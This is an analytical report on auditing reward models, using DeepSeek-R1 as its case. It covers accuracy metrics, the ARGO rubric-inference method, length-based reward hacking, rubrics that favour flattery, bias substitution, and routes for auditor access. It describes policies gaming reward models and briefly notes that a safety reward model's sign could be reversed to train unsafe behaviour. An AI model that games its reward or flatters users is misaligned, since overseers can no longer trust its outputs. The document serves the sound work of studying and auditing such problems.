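Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the two scores in the published results is about 0.7. It drops to about −0.7 without the three models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels. The highest-scoring reward models were trained from a different starting model than the policy, and some others were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to these mismatches. A mismatch is less likely with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model because it has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1.

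Other researchers also found that accuracy does not reliably predict how well a reward model works in use. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training with those models.

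*R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between reward models' accuracy and training results on one dataset, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also checks the models' stated reasons. But the reward models compared all had accuracies of about 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation.

Reward hacking probably explains some of these results. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more for the final model than the reward model's benchmark score. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

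A reward model's accuracy is more useful for identifying a bad model than for confirming a good one. If DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model agreed with people only 55% of the time, its scores could hardly have tracked helpfulness. But an outsider would learn little about DeepSeek-R1 from whether the figure was 75% or 85%.

### Labelling guidelines

With the guidelines used for DeepSeek's 106,000 safety labels, outsiders could see whether the labels were meant to follow the 11-point standard for its external filter. They would then know which answers DeepSeek intended to discourage, and could test the model's behaviour to find out how far it succeeded.

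An outsider would also need a sample of the labels to see how the labellers handled doubtful cases, such as the full answer to the cleaning-products question. A small sample would be enough. If reviewers applying the guidelines agreed with 380 of 400 randomly chosen labels, the 95% interval for the overall agreement rate would be about 93% to 97%. This would show that the labels followed the guidelines, but the reward model could still have learned something else from them.

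### Permission to query the reward model

An outsider with query access could submit a prompt and an answer and receive a score, without seeing the reward model's weights. The scores would settle some questions that DeepSeek-R1's behaviour can't. For example, the safety reward model might class all three answers to the cleaning-products question as safe, or all three as unsafe. Either can produce the same tuned model, but three queries would show which is true.

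Queries also make it easy to test for a suspected preference. If an evaluator adds a compliment to 500 answers and the helpfulness score rises for 450 of them, the reward model rewards compliments. Finding preferences that nobody suspects is harder.

OpenAI developed a method for this called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe it as a search for a written rubric that leads a judge model to make the same choices as the reward model. If *x* is a prompt with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the search minimises

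$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\; P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A an 82% chance of being preferred. A rubric that leads the judge to estimate 80% has a divergence of about 0.001 on that pair, while one that leads it to estimate 40% has a divergence of about 0.37, so the search favours the first rubric.

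In each round of ARGO, a language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge model applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Each rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and the prompt for the next round includes feedback on earlier attempts.

OpenAI tried this on two reward models for chat. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first favoured concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them, as well as confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and it penalised excessive caution. The rubric for the second put more weight on accuracy and direct answers, favoured refusals under 60 words, and penalised false claims such as having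 sent an email.

OpenAI warns that optimising for the first set of preferences could produce the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o. But the two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the rubrics don't reflect only a difference in taste. A third reward model, for web pages, gave visual layout more weight than function and preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

The researchers checked the rubrics by measuring how often a judge using them agreed with the reward model on pairs held out from the search. For ordinary users, agreement was about 76%. Rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in those choices.

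Since guessing would give 50%, 76% is good evidence that the rubrics captured some of the reward model's preferences, but they failed to predict about a quarter of its choices. A preference for the developer's own products might affect only 2% of pairs, and a rubric could miss it entirely without losing much agreement. A criterion could also predict choices only because it correlates with what the reward model favors, so an evaluator should test each criterion on pairs of responses that differ only on that criterion.

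ARGO could be useful for DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek published the instructions that produced its helpfulness labels. An outsider with query access to the helpfulness reward model could run ARGO on it and compare the resulting rubric with those instructions. If the rubric rewarded a confident tone, which isn't in the instructions, the outsider would have a specific preference to investigate.

### Weights and training data

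With the weights, an outsider could run unlimited queries and study the reward model's internal activity. The training data would help explain what they found. For example, if the helpfulness reward model favours flattery, but the flattering answer was preferred in only half of the training pairs that were otherwise similar, the labels probably did not cause this.

Even a fully public reward model can be hard to interpret. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which was designed to be interpretable. It gives each answer 19 scores with names such as "helpfulness" and "safety", then combines them into one reward. Because the weight of each score depends on the prompt, no single direction in the model's activations can represent the reward for every prompt, as *reward-lens* (2026) points out.

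Scores labelled "helpfulness" and "safety" may not measure those qualities accurately. An audit published only as a forum post, without peer review, tested whether each score predicted people's choices. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the safety score was higher for the answer people chose 52% of the time, and the helpfulness score 43% of the time. On RewardBench, where many of the pairs test one specific quality, the safety score was right 85% of the time.

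The poor result on Anthropic's data is weaker evidence against the helpfulness score than it looks. The author took the first 800 pairs from a file that combines helpfulness and harmlessness data, so most of them could have been harmlessness pairs. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only for helpfulness did worse than chance on harmlessness pairs. A sound helpfulness score could therefore have an accuracy below 50% on this sample.

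The audit also found that, on about 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the safety score picked the more helpful answer 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness score. The 4-point gap could be chance, but a score that measured only safety should have been close to 50%. DeepSeek's safety reward model could also measure more than safety, and an outsider would need pairs that differ only in safety to find out.

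### From the reward model to the trained model

A reward model's effect also depends on the policy it trains. Suppose two reward models both rank a full explanation first, advice to read the labels second, and a refusal last. One gives these answers rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, but the second gives a much weaker training signal.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, tested this with six reward models and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used ArmoRM as the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with how widely each reward model's scores varied, and −0.28 with each reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers.

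The figure is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied very little. The effect is probably weaker for DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek's algorithm divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores and the algorithm in this experiment did not.

Some reward model mistakes can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that training can stall around mediocre answers that the policy already gives often. A reward model that wrongly gives those answers a low score can speed up progress towards better ones.

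In the earlier example of training that stops early, the first step mainly raised the logit of the advice to read the labels, because the policy so rarely gave the full explanation. If the reward model gives the advice a reward of 0 instead of the correct 1, the logits of the refusal, the advice and the full explanation change by about −0.01, −0.01 and 0.02, so only the full explanation's logit rises. An outsider checking the reward model alone would count this as an error, although it steers the policy towards the best answer.

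Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is. These usually predicted the tuned model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Correcting a reward model can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against the reward model that had topped RewardBench 2. In some runs, they discouraged long answers by subtracting 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the Llama model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

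Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the policy goes on to write new answers that aren't in the test set. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed.

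DeepSeek made this kind of correction when it balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Publishing the reward model would let outsiders use a test set to check whether it still favoured longer answers. They would also need to check whether it had come to favour something else, such as confidence. To do this, they could optimise a policy against the reward model and measure several traits in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models. The distilled 14B and 32B models would be reasonable choices, though neither would necessarily respond as Dev3 did.

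A training curve would be more direct evidence because it comes from the run itself. If human ratings and reward scores both rose steadily through the last 400 steps, that would be strong evidence against harmful over-optimisation of helpfulness. DeepSeek would need a separate curve for safety. Neither curve could show whether an unstated aim had also shaped the answers, unless someone measured that aim too.

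### Why developers keep reward models private

Commercial secrecy is an obvious reason to withhold a reward model. Preference data can be expensive to collect, and a competitor with the reward model could use it to train a similar chat model without paying for the labels. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the weights, but a much weaker one against publishing accuracy figures, which would help a competitor very little.

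A developer may also worry that others will train their models to score well on a published reward model. If other companies did this with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, a high score would no longer be useful evidence of helpfulness. DeepSeek could avoid this by publishing a reward model it no longer uses, or by keeping a separate one for testing.

Misuse is a more serious concern for safety rewards. Someone could reverse the sign of a safety reward model's scores and train a policy to give the answers the reward model was meant to discourage. Detailed guidelines could also show people where the rules are weakest. For DeepSeek-R1, the extra risk may be small, since its weights are public and the model already gives unsafe answers to most adversarial prompts. The extra risk is greater for a company whose model is closed and better protected.

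Confidential access largely addresses all three concerns. An auditor could sign a non-disclosure agreement, query the reward model on the developer's computers and publish only the conclusions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to a system's inner workings and to information about its development, and discusses safeguards for providing both. The auditing games with planted aims give this view some support, particularly on the value of training data.

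*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the advantages of black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a system's outputs. These audits test how the system behaves and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as a minimum, so the two positions are largely compatible. Even access to the finished model's weights isn't enough to evaluate claims about rewards.

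If an auditor's access to the reward model is confidential, everyone else must trust the auditor's account. The auditor should at least publish the form of access, the number of queries and any restrictions on what it could report, because "We examined the reward model" could mean anything from reading an accuracy figure to retraining a policy.

### Who can ask for access

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, which suggests that voluntary disclosure has been limited. The European Commission has the strongest legal route to access. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by requesting documents and evaluating models through an API or other technical means. The act requires technical documentation to state what a model is designed to optimise for.

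A regulator could reasonably read that as covering the rewards, but the act doesn't mention reward models. It also exempts many open-source models from this documentation requirement unless they pose a systemic risk, and the exemption may apply to DeepSeek-R1. Any documents the Commission obtained would not automatically become public.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. These documents may describe outside evaluations, but the law doesn't require a developer to let an auditor query its reward model.

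Voluntary agreements could provide more access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. These evaluators could, in principle, query a company's reward models and see its training curves. Because the pledges are voluntary, the companies decide whether to include that access. An evaluator negotiating the terms should ask for the exact reward models used for the released version, the checkpoint from just before training on preference rewards began, and permission to publish any refusal.
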